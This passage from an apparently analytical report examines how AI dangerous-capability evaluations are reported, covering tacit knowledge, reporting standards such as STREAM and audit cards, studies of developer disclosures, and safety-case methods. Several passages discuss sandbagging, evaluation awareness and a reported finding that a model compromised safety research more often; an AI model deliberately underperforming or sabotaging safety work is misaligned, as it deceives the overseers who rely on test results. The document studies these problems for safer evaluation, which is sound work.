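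Lahsen also found it hard to tell producers from users, since scientists at several sites built different parts of the models. The same difficulty would arise with AI. METR produced the time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was a user of the benchmark scores and internal incidents that OpenAI shared with it.

The evidence for the trough comes from other technologies, so whether it applies to AI evaluations is still an open hypothesis. Chaudhury (2019), in *Donald MacKenzie’s Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars*, suggested that MacKenzie's ideas about military testing "may be applied" to AI, but only as a proposal for research. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to ask testers and readers how confident they are in the same results, and then find out who was right. People in the trough could be overconfident, or the testers could be worrying about details that don't change the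 conclusion.

### What testers could write down

Most of the missing knowledge could easily be written down. The team with the 40 tasks could have written: "The model had one attempt at each of 40 tasks. It solved 12 and refused four, and six runs crashed." Readers could then calculate every figure in the table. METR did the equivalent for GPT-5.6 Sol in one paragraph.

The laser case partly supports this view. Collins reports that the early articles were mainly meant to establish who had done the work first, and that scientists deliberately withheld information. One said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins accepts that a laboratory might one day build the laser from published sources. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and even manufacturers' part numbers. But an American laboratory trying to follow it still telephoned its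 authors first, and changed its electrode material as a result.

In the Nth Country Experiment, the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no background in nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* reports that they produced a design, though they didn't have to build it. Capable readers can evidently reconstruct a great deal, but these physicists could work out missing steps from the laws of physics. A reviewer can't work out that six runs crashed that way. Testers can easily write down such facts about particular runs, which are almost impossible for anyone else to reconstruct.

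Collins's sapphire paper divides tacit knowledge into five kinds, which help distinguish what testers could have written down but did not from what they could not write down. The AI examples here are invented.

| Kind of knowledge | Example from Collins | Possible example in an AI evaluation | Could a report include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed: held back, or cut for space | The vacuum used in trial runs | How many runs ended in refusals | Yes |
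| Mismatched salience: the writer doesn't realise that the reader needs it | The very short thread that held the crystal | The team restarted any run with a tool error | Yes, once someone thinks to ask |
| Ostensive: easy to show but hard to put into words | The right amount of grease | What a half-hearted attempt by the model looks like | Partly, with sample transcripts |
| Unrecognised: nobody knows that it matters | The varnish that Stradivari's apprentices learned to use | A phrase in the prompt that discourages the model | Only by accident, if the team publishes the whole prompt |
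| Uncognizable: people do it without knowing how | Speaking grammatically | Sensing that a model's answer is odd | No |

On this evidence, the opposing view is right about most of what a reader of "30 per cent" is missing. It is weaker on whether the testers tried hard enough. Even if they published every prompt and transcript, a reader without their experience might not recognise a half-hearted attempt. More detail can make things worse if the reader has no way to tell which parts matter, as the laboratory that struggled with its electrodes found.

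Collins suggests that scientists could partly get round this by reporting how hard a result was to get, including how many months and runs it took at first and how many it takes now. In the example, the team could add that it tried three prompts over two weeks and scored 20, 25 and then 30 per cent. That sentence would not give a reader a better feel for the model, but it would show that the score was still rising when the team stopped.

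## What a report must state, and how often reports state it

Testers could write down most of what readers are missing, but they have to think of it first, which a checklist makes easier. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a reporting standard for benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test a model's chemical and biological abilities. Its checklist has 28 items in six groups. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

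A grader gives each item one point if the developer has provided all or most of the required information, half a point if it has provided only a stated minimum, and zero otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders can scrutinise the tests properly only if the report earns full marks on every item.

### The wrong conclusions that STREAM guards against

The first three items connect a test to a threat. The developer has to name the threat scenario, explain which scores would count for or against the dangerous ability, and print a sample question with an answer. Without the scenario, a low score on a skill that attackers don't need could wrongly reassure a reader. In the standard's sample text, an imaginary developer worries about a small group with undergraduate-level training and about $15,000. The group's main obstacle is laboratory technique, so the developer tests whether the model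 can troubleshoot experiments. A reader who knows this can ask whether written advice would make up for a lack of laboratory practice.

A threshold can also be more informative in one direction than the other. In another sample, science undergraduates score 60 per cent on a multiple-choice test that is probably much easier than real laboratory work. A model that scores lower very likely lacks expert ability, but only further tests could show whether a model that scores higher has it. The sample question shows readers what kind of knowledge is tested, since "bioweapons knowledge" could mean anything from school biology to a full laboratory protocol.

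Nine items cover how the team built and graded the test, including the number of questions, the form of the answers, and who wrote and checked the answer key. These details stop a reader from mistaking a grading problem for a lack of ability. For example, a rigid answer key might reject a correct answer for using different units. If people graded the answers, the developer should give their qualifications and say how often they disagreed, because a precise-looking score means less when experts can't agree on what a good answer is. If a model graded them, the developer should say whether anyone compared its grades with a person's, because automated graders can favour answers from their own family of models.

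The next three items cover elicitation. The developer has to state which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were on, and what prompts, tools and limits it used. If refusals affected the results, it should also say how common they were. In the invented example about X, readers would then have known about the 100 refusals behind the score of 18 per cent.

Developers should also report a typical score, the uncertainty around it, and what happened under other conditions. In STREAM's sample table, an imaginary model averages 47.3 per cent in the standard set-up and 52.6 per cent with additional scaffolding, which is software that helps a model work through a task. With more generous limits and the best of five attempts, the score is 63.7 per cent. Elsewhere, the sample text gives human experts an average of 62 per cent. If all these figures came from one test, the developer could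 make the model look clearly worse than experts or slightly better by choosing which row to publish.

Five items deal with comparing a model's score with other scores, such as those of human experts. A score of 60 per cent may look mediocre to a reader who doesn't know that experts scored only 40. The developer should describe the experts and their working conditions, because they may have come from the wrong field, or had little time and no reason to try hard. A developer that has no human scores should explain why and offer another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues warn against relying on earlier models for this, because each new model may look only a little more capable than the last while the whole series becomes dangerous.

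The last five items concern the verdict. The developer should explain:

- which results supported the verdict, so that a reader doesn't give every test equal weight;
- what would have changed it, and whether anyone outside the company knew this in advance;
- how much the model might improve over the next few months, because a verdict can go out of date;
- how long the safety team had to consider the results before release;
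- whether anyone disagreed.

The sample answer on what would have changed the verdict lists five conditions, any three of which would have put the model in a higher risk tier. Two of them are that the model improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points and that testers get past its safeguards at least 40 per cent of the time. A reader with this list can see how close the model came to the higher tier, and can object if the conditions seem too hard to meet.

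### Who did the testing

STREAM covers the testers in much less detail than the test. Four months earlier, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) had proposed a form that covers the testers too. An audit card records who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. The evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

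This information helps a reader decide how much to trust a finding of "no serious danger". A team that spent two days with the public version of a model could easily miss something that another team would find in six weeks with the safeguards removed. Who pays and selects the evaluators matters because a developer could choose ones who are likely to be lenient. An audit card should also list what would make the findings obsolete, such as substantial further training, so that a regulator can tell when to ask for new tests.

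*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary that lists each score beside its benchmark, metric and prompting method. Fields marked "N.A." show omissions that a reader of an ordinary model card might not notice. On the sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, every field for safety tests and outside risk assessments is marked this way. The entry still doesn't distinguish a test that nobody ran from a result that nobody published. Dhar and colleagues also want developers to name a team that will answer challenges to the card, with published deadlines.

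*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that gathers published results and flags missing test settings. It also shows whether the developer or someone else reported each score, and warns when two reports disagree, which no single system card could do. Researchers can see the technical details, while other readers get a plain-language summary. If nobody recorded the prompts, for example, the summary states that how the model "was prompted during testing is not documented".

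### How much developers report

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro because they were among the most detailed available. Usually two of the researchers graded each benchmark separately, and then all three settled the disagreements. For Gemini, only one did the initial grading. They then sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment.

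A composite of the best reporting on each item from any of the three documents fully satisfied eight of 23 items and partly satisfied another eight. None of the documents satisfied the remaining seven. Reporting on individual benchmarks was worse than the composite.

| Report and benchmark | Items at least partly satisfied | Items that applied |
|---|---|---|
| o3, ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 | 20 |
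| o3, long-form biorisk questions | 8 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4, best-reported benchmark | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-reported benchmarks | 5 | 19 |

All three researchers also helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own idea of what matters, and they accept that other graders could reasonably disagree. The developers had published these reports before the standard existed, so the counts describe ordinary practice in early 2025 at companies that already disclosed more than most, not how developers would respond to the standard.

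The omissions affected what readers could conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests.

OpenAI's report had a different problem. On a virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent, which suggested that the new model was no better at this work. OpenAI had asked for one correct choice per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended asking for every correct choice, and on that harder version o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. Scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling. OpenAI could not have followed the recommendation before it was published, but it could have warned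 readers about the effect of the format. It explained a similar change to ProtocolQA clearly.

The seven items that nobody satisfied included a sample question, full details of elicitation, and a concrete account of what would have changed the verdict. For one of Anthropic's tests, a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.

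Staufer and colleagues found a different pattern when they scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 against the audit card. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, which covers selection, payment and conflicts of interest. Only three reports gave any details on integrity, mostly about people recruited for human comparisons. No report stated what would make its findings obsolete. The averages for four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so a reader can't assume that a company has one standard of reporting.

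Reuel and colleagues applied their software to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. Of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' entries for these pairs contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6 per cent of them on average. The median benchmark had 10.7 per cent of the documentation the researchers wanted.

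Those figures cover only what reached the database, which may omit settings published in an appendix. The schema also has fields that nobody filled in, such as a link to a plan registered before the test, which makes low completeness scores more likely. More worrying for readers, 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. In about half of the 181 groups of results with scores from several organisations, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold.

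Two studies presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 checked claims instead of forms. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a project that runs standard tests on many models. It rated 38.1 per cent of the claims as well supported and 20.1 per cent as unsubstantiated, which leaves 41.8 per cent in between. Safety claims had the worst ratings, with 26.3 per cent well supported and 28.1 per cent unsubstantiated.

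The overall figure of 38.1 per cent has an interval of 33.5 to 42.8, but another grader might have set a different threshold for "well supported". The sample also mixes developers' own cards with outside test reports, so the result may not apply to the system cards of the largest companies. In *From Claim to Check*, Archie Chaudhury examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 developers and could directly verify only 21 per cent of the claims from what the developers had released. Chaudhury presents this small audit as a proof of concept. The two percentages come from different scales, but both suggest that readers have to take many claims largely on trust.

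### Why developers leave things out

Some of the missing information could help an attacker. A detailed sample question about a pathogen might contain part of a recipe, and a list of successful ways around a model's safeguards would help anyone trying to repeat them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest redacting these details from the public report and giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which then publishes a statement about what it saw. A report redacted this way can still earn full marks. In their sample question, the pathogen and the laboratory steps are blacked out, but a reader can still see the kind of task and its difficulty.

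Developers can protect trade secrets in the same way. Elicitation methods may be commercially valuable, and Reed and colleagues think this could explain why no report described them fully. The reader then has to take the outside body's word that the elicitation was good, without learning why. That is still better than taking the developer's word alone, if the body knows enough to judge and is free to criticise. METR has made judgements of this kind about redactions.

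Neither concern justifies leaving out the number of questions, the uncertainty around a score or the results of human experts on a public benchmark. Publishing one sample question is also much less likely to spoil a test than publishing all of them.

Length is a more practical objection. Safety teams often work to tight release schedules, and filling in forms could leave them less time for testing. Staufer and colleagues accept that this would be hardest on small organisations. McCaslin and colleagues reply that a few sentences are enough for many items, and they provide a three-page template. But the developer has to complete part of it again for every benchmark, and readers have limited time too. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers tend to read evaluation reports only at a high level. The plain-language summaries in EVALUATION CARDS might help those readers. People interviewed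 about the summaries were mostly positive, but that doesn't show that they understood the evidence behind them.

### Strong results without a reason for the verdict

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows how AI companies handle safety, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often reported that their models did well on dangerous tasks, then concluded that the models were safe enough without explaining how that followed. This complaint is more serious than one about missing details.

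His example from OpenAI was o3. The company said its models were close to, but not yet capable of, giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Of the four biology tests it reported, o3 matched or beat human experts on three and did so well on the other that OpenAI said the test was nearing its ceiling. A reader might reasonably take these results as evidence that o3 could help a novice. OpenAI didn't explain why they supported the opposite conclusion, or what result would have changed its mind.

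The conclusion could still have been right. Answering difficult questions is different from guiding a novice through months of laboratory work, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to think o3 couldn't do the latter. But a reader would have had to supply those reasons. *Validating Claims About AI*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, suggests that readers ask what the developer is claiming, what it tested, and whether the test supports the claim. Stein-Perlman complains that companies answered the second question much better than the third.

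Reed and colleagues' comparison supports him, since none of the three reports stated concretely what would have changed the verdict. The support isn't fully independent, because he gave feedback on STREAM. Reed and colleagues are more sympathetic to the companies than he is. OpenAI already used indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but not how results would combine into a verdict. Evaluation is a young field, and a company may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a fixed rule. Reed and colleagues think it could still publish a rough list of worrying results in advance and explain any later change of mind.

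Stein-Perlman also thought companies were underestimating their models. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, counting a single attempt at each task. When it later allowed several attempts, the score was about 0.72.

Later system cards are probably longer and more detailed, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving. It is less clear whether the verdicts have become easier to follow. In July 2026, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that Anthropic gave more information than its rivals about competing models and about contamination, which happens when test questions have leaked into a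 model's training data. But Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce several of its strongest results, because these depended on internal test software or on settings that customers can't use.

Simula's strongest criticism was about a result that Anthropic did disclose. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, included in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Simula's researchers said that the card reported this finding quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 had comparable problems. The ratio alone doesn't show how serious the change was, because a sevenfold increase could mean a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 7 in 10,000 or from 10% to 70%. Anthropic would get credit on a checklist for reporting the result, but a reader who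 stopped at the headline would come away with the wrong impression.

### Complete reports that still mislead

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could satisfy every item in STREAM with a bad test, and they warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. They expect a full report to give outsiders enough information to notice a bad test, which assumes that the developer knows what went wrong and reports it honestly.

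Some items apply only in certain circumstances, such as the requirement to report any unusual feature of the scoring. If a report doesn't mention one, a grader can't tell whether there was none or the developer left it out, and the standard's designers admit that such omissions may not affect the score. None of the 28 items covers evaluation awareness or sandbagging, so a developer could complete the whole form accurately for a model that had failed on purpose.

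McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars as a reason for better reporting. The cars contained software that reduced emissions when it detected a test, so even a fuller, completely accurate account of the test might have given readers no useful information about the cars on the road.

A low disclosure score is also ambiguous. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores 16 companies on what they have made public about promises from 2023. Eleven received zero for securing their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A zero could mean that a company has poor security, or that it has excellent security but has published nothing about it.

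How much readers learn from fuller disclosure is also uncertain. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes three ways rules on disclosing training data can fail. The required information may not serve the rule's purpose, the rule may not be enforced, or the disclosure may not change what developers do or what the public understands. The same could happen with system cards. In the studies above, researchers graded documents or counted missing fields. These methods can show that a necessary fact is missing, but not whether readers could use it if it were included.

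Researchers could find that out by giving one group of reviewers an ordinary system card and another group a version that satisfies STREAM, then asking both groups the kind of question that separated Ruth from Daniel.

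## What a structured safety argument adds for a reader, and what it can hide

OpenAI's report on o3 showed readers the model's biology scores but not why the company thought those scores supported a reassuring verdict. A safety case is meant to supply that reasoning. Its writer has to set out the steps from the evidence to the conclusion, so that a reader can accept some steps and dispute others.

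### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case in terms of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results. An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence, or from smaller claims, to a larger claim. The top claim is the conclusion the developer wants readers to accept, and the smaller claims supporting it are called sub-claims.

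The developer that tested its model on X could build a small safety case from the results that Ruth and Daniel read. X has five stages, and the model failed at stage four in all 100 runs and never refused.

| Part of the case | What the developer claims | What supports it | A question for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The released model will not enable a novice working alone to do X | The four claims below | What if the novice has a friend who can do stage four? |
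| Sub-claim | A novice cannot get past stage four without help | Advice from outside specialists | Has any novice managed it from published instructions? |
| Sub-claim | A model that could give that help would succeed at some of the ten stage-four tasks | The specialists' review of the tasks | Could a model give useful advice and still fail all ten? |
| Sub-claim | The tested model cannot do any of those tasks | 100 failed runs, with no refusals | How hard did the testers try, and could the model have failed on purpose? |
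| Side claim | The released model is no more capable at stage four than the tested one | A record of changes since the tests | Which tools do customers get that the testers did not use? |

A side claim states a condition that the argument needs. If all four supporting claims are true, the top claim must be true. A novice who did X with only the model's help would have needed that help at stage four, and a model able to give it would have succeeded at some of the tasks.

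The score of 18 per cent does not appear in this safety case, so Ruth, who thought the conclusion depended on it, would find that no step uses it. Daniel worked out for himself why stage four mattered, but a reader of the safety case would almost certainly see why.

A reader can also object more precisely to a safety case. Someone who distrusts a table of scores may only be able to say that the numbers look high. With the safety case, the same person could accept the test results and the specialists' advice but object that the developer has added a search tool since the tests.

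Dividing X into five neat stages simplifies it, but that doesn't make the safety case a bad one. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) uses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehoods" for simplifications that aren't strictly true but help people see what matters. The five stages are helpful if real novices get stuck at stage four, but misleading if there is a way round it.

### Evidence and defeaters

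"The model failed all 100 runs" reports what the testers saw. "The model cannot do these tasks" is an interpretation, and it needs an argument of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, suggest judging evidence by how well it separates a claim from its opposite. One of the measures they discuss is

(*P*(*e* | *c*) − *P*(*e* | not *c*)) / (*P*(*e* | *c*) + *P*(*e* | not *c*))

Here *P*(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *P*(*e* | not *c*) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A result near 1 means the evidence is strong, a result near 0 means it is useless, and a negative result means it counts against the claim.

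A model that could not do the stage-four tasks would certainly fail all 100 runs. Suppose that, if the claim is false, the model tries its best and succeeds in 5 per cent of runs. If the runs were independent, it would fail all 100 with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. The measure is then (1 − 0.006)/(1 + 0.006), or about 0.99.

Suppose instead that, if the claim is false, the model can do the tasks but fails them on purpose. It would also fail all 100 runs, so the measure is (1 − 1)/(1 + 1), which is 0. The 100 failures are strong evidence against the model having a small ability that it is trying to use, but they are no evidence against sandbagging, and another thousand runs of the same test wouldn't provide any.

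Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend putting numbers into the formula. They think it is often enough to ask the question and answer "low", "medium" or "high". In their example, engineers check a test-grading tool against the previous version of a system. Asking whether the requirements have changed since that version exposes a possible weakness, because the check can't show how the tool handles new requirements.

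A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would break a step of the argument. Sandbagging would be an *undercutting* defeater, because the model might still be unable to do the tasks, but the failed runs would no longer be evidence of that. An outside tester getting the model to complete a stage-four task would be a *rebutting* defeater, because it would directly contradict the claim. Either would also break the support for the top claim, which depends on the model being unable to do the tasks.

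A developer can respond to a defeater by showing that it is mistaken, by changing the system or the argument, or by accepting it as a remaining doubt and explaining why. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to record each defeater and their response in the safety case, much as safety engineers keep a log of hazards. Without such a record, a reader who thinks of sandbagging can't tell whether the developer ruled it out or never considered it.

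### Diagrams and Assurance 2.0

In the 1970s, structured safety cases began to require an argument explaining how a system's design and tests combined to make it safe. Notations for drawing these arguments followed in the 1990s. Writers usually arrange a case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Claims-Arguments-Evidence is named after the three parts of a case. Goal Structuring Notation calls claims "goals" and the reasoning between them "strategies", and it also has a place for context, such as the list of hazards the developer has identified. *Resolute* (2014) described Goal Structuring Notation as the most popular notation at the time.

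When a safety case is drawn as a diagram, a line between evidence and a claim can look like an argument even if nobody has written one. Feakins and colleagues found an example in Goemans and colleagues (2024), *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which uses Claims-Arguments-Evidence to argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. The template links evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument to explain why that evidence is sufficient.

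Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's attempt to make such gaps harder to overlook. They use the broader term "assurance case", which covers security and other properties as well as safety. They originally allowed only five kinds of argument step and have since added a sixth. Wherever possible, the claims below a step should guarantee the claim above it, not just suggest it. If they don't, the writer has to add a side claim or admit the gap.

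*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) discusses an example from Michael Holloway, a safety researcher at NASA. A teenager wants his friend Tim to drive him to a game, and the teenager's father wants to know whether Tim is a safe driver. Tim has met the legal requirements, has never had an accident and has a good reputation, and nothing in his life is likely to make him drive worse than usual. These reasons are sensible, but the father still has to ask whether they are the most important ones and whether they are enough. To answer that, he would need to know about accidents among young drivers in general.

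Bloomfield and Rushby would keep that general knowledge in a separate document and cite it in the argument. This makes the argument much easier to follow, but the reader then has to open the other document or trust it. In the case about X, the words "advice from outside specialists" might refer to months of careful work or a single phone call.

Under the method, reviewers should accept a case only when they and the writer have considered every reasonable objection and no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Reviewers don't have to rebuild the case, but they should understand the reasons behind it and make "deep dives" into areas that interest them. At the end they write a "sentencing statement", which sets out their understanding of the system, their assessment of the case and their decision. A reviewer with only the published text could write such a statement but might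 not be able to make the deep dives. According to Rushby, outside reviewers have since used the method to structure a review of a Google DeepMind safety case.

### How much confidence four good premises give

Suppose the developer is 90 per cent sure of each of the four claims that support the top claim about X. The argument works only if all four are true. If the doubts about them are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent.

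The doubts may not be independent. If a reader knows only the confidence in each of *n* claims, *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the chance that all of them are true lies between these limits:

max(0, *c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ *P*(all true) ≤ min(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ)

If an argument needs four claims to be true and each has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the argument has a 60 to 90 per cent chance of holding. Out of 100 equally likely possibilities, each claim is false in ten. The argument fails in 40 and holds in 60 if no two claims are false in the same possibility, but it holds in 90 if all four are false in the same ten.

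| How the doubts about the four claims are related | Chance that all four are true |
|---|---|
| No two claims are ever false together | 60% |
| The doubts are independent | 66% |
| Two claims always stand or fall together, and the rest are independent | 73% |
| All four claims stand or fall together | 90% |

The people who wrote the case may know which row is closest to failing. Perhaps the same two specialists said that novices get stuck at stage four and also approved the stage-four tasks. If they misunderstood the stage, both claims could be false. The safety case lists each piece of advice separately, so a reader could easily mistake the two for independent support.

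These figures are the chance that the argument holds, which is not quite the chance that the model is safe. If the argument about stage four is wrong, the model could still be safe because novices might get stuck at another stage, but the developer has given the reader no reason to believe they would.

The difference between 66 and 90 per cent matters most when the developer claims that a risk is very low. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula for this:

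overall risk = *P* × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose the risk is 1 in 100,000 if the argument is right and 100 in 100,000 if it is wrong. With 90 per cent confidence in the argument, the overall risk is about 11 in 100,000. With 66 per cent confidence, it is about 35 in 100,000. In both cases nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so a reader who remembers only "1 in 100,000" would badly underestimate the risk.

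Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied this kind of arithmetic to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim was that the developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. This required monitoring to detect any novel attack within a day (estimated confidence 48 per cent), staff to update the safety case within five days (81 per cent), and the developer to take the system offline within one more day (56 per cent). Multiplying these figures gives about 22 per cent confidence in the claim, and the lower limit is zero.

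Bloomfield and Rushby later argued that 22 per cent is the right answer here. Each estimate already assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, so multiplying them gives an exact result. Stating this assumption would save a reader from considering everything between 0 and 48 per cent.

Multiplying the confidence in each claim makes long arguments look very weak, since 20 independent claims at 90 per cent each would give only 12 per cent overall. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both the product and the lower limit, but now mostly keep them for steps where every claim is necessary. If testing and a separate analysis of the code both support the same claim, one can make up for the weaknesses of the other. With 95 per cent confidence from the tests and 90 per cent from the analysis, the combined doubt is 5 per cent of 10 per cent, so confidence rises to 99.5 per cent. This assumes that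 the two methods have independent weaknesses, and if someone is only 90 per cent sure of that, confidence falls to about 90 per cent.

### The criticism of numerical confidence

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, knew of little evidence that any proposed method for quantifying confidence would give trustworthy results when safety engineers used it. People who propose these methods usually present an example with a plausible answer rather than run controlled experiments or check the methods against historical cases.

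Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods by changing details in the original examples and, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, got implausible results from every one. In one example, a system's safety depended on whether its engineers had listed all the hazards. Reducing confidence that the list was complete from 99.9 per cent to 0.01 per cent reduced confidence in the system's safety only from about 90 per cent to 86 per cent.

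Another example concerned methods that average the confidence in several claims. Two claims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent. Splitting the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, each still at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new. A writer could use this to make a weak argument look stronger without stating anything false.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only after checking that the argument is logically sound. Nobody would accept a claim with 0.01 per cent confidence as true, so the case about hazards would fail that check. They also call the divided-claim example contrived, because each smaller claim would normally have less evidence behind it and so deserve less confidence.

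This is a fair defence of their method, but it relies mostly on the person who judges whether the argument is sound. That person would probably notice a claim that almost nobody believes, but would be much less likely to notice a false claim that everybody believes, and the calculation would then give that false claim a high number.

Verbal and numerical estimates can both mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, and the Challenger space shuttle, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' concerns about seals in cold weather. Bloomfield and Rushby see numbers mainly as a way to compare arguments and find weak points. Practitioners seem unconvinced by Assurance 2.0 so far. Barrett and colleagues cite a study of 19 practitioners in which no more than two named it as a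 way to gain confidence in a case, though they chose the method because it was among the most developed.

### Objections to safety cases as a method

People building a case for a system may look for evidence in its favour and explain away the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this confirmation bias is a natural concern and note that some people consider it endemic to assurance cases. Good outside reviewers can counteract it, but they tend to get involved late. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015) warns that cases become "self-righteous" when developers assess themselves, as AI companies commonly do.

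As one remedy, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a "countercase", an argument that the system is *not* safe, perhaps written by a different team. The team would need only one strong objection, which for X might be a single transcript of the model completing a stage-four task. But a team that worked entirely on its own might raise objections unrelated to the original argument. The remedy is also new, and Bloomfield and Rushby were still planning to evaluate it when they proposed it.

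Feakins and colleagues discuss a criticism from Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This answers the objection for safety cases as the older industries intend them, but not for a case written to justify a finished model. Feakins and colleagues agree that AI safety cases could become paper safety for this reason.

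Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, show why tests alone could never be enough. If all we know about a system is that it has run for a certain number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about 50 per cent. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion hours would take around 115,000 years of testing, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

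AI developers may not have comparable design knowledge to add to their tests. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2022 that an assurance case "cannot create" the reasons why a system is safe. Someone can look for those reasons after building the system, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this may be impossible for AI, which lacks the kind of structure that could supply them. Lee and colleagues also note that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A company that builds a product on another company's model also faces the risk that the model will change without notice after the safety case is finished.

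Buhl, Sett and colleagues are more optimistic in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They argue that safety cases would help companies and governments oversee AI, partly because the method is flexible enough to keep up with rapid changes in models and safeguards. They think developers can already produce rudimentary cases. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have tried to show how by writing templates and sketches of arguments that a model lacks dangerous abilities or that its developer can control it.

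Buhl and colleagues cite the use of safety cases in nuclear power, aviation and other industries as one reason for this optimism. Feakins and colleagues doubt this reasoning, because success there is a reason to expect success with AI only if developers adopt the methods that made it possible. Both groups still want safety cases for AI, and Buhl and colleagues themselves expect that developers will need significant research breakthroughs to write adequate cases for future systems.

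### Whether readers understand more

Safety engineers have long expected structured arguments to help reviewers. Weaver, Despotou and colleagues claim in *Combining Software Evidence* that a structured notation lets reviewers determine whether the evidence as a whole satisfies the requirements. Researchers could test this by planting a gap in an argument, giving some readers the argument as a diagram and others the same argument in prose, and counting how many in each group find the gap.

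People can say they found a diagram helpful without understanding the argument any better. The studies that Bloomfield and Rushby mention in their 2025 report mostly explore users' opinions and experiences of evaluating cases. Bloomfield explains that such opinions can mislead because people often think they understand a complicated system in detail until someone asks them to explain it step by step, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. A neat diagram could make the illusion worse, because reviewers may mistake a coherent or familiar argument for one they understand.

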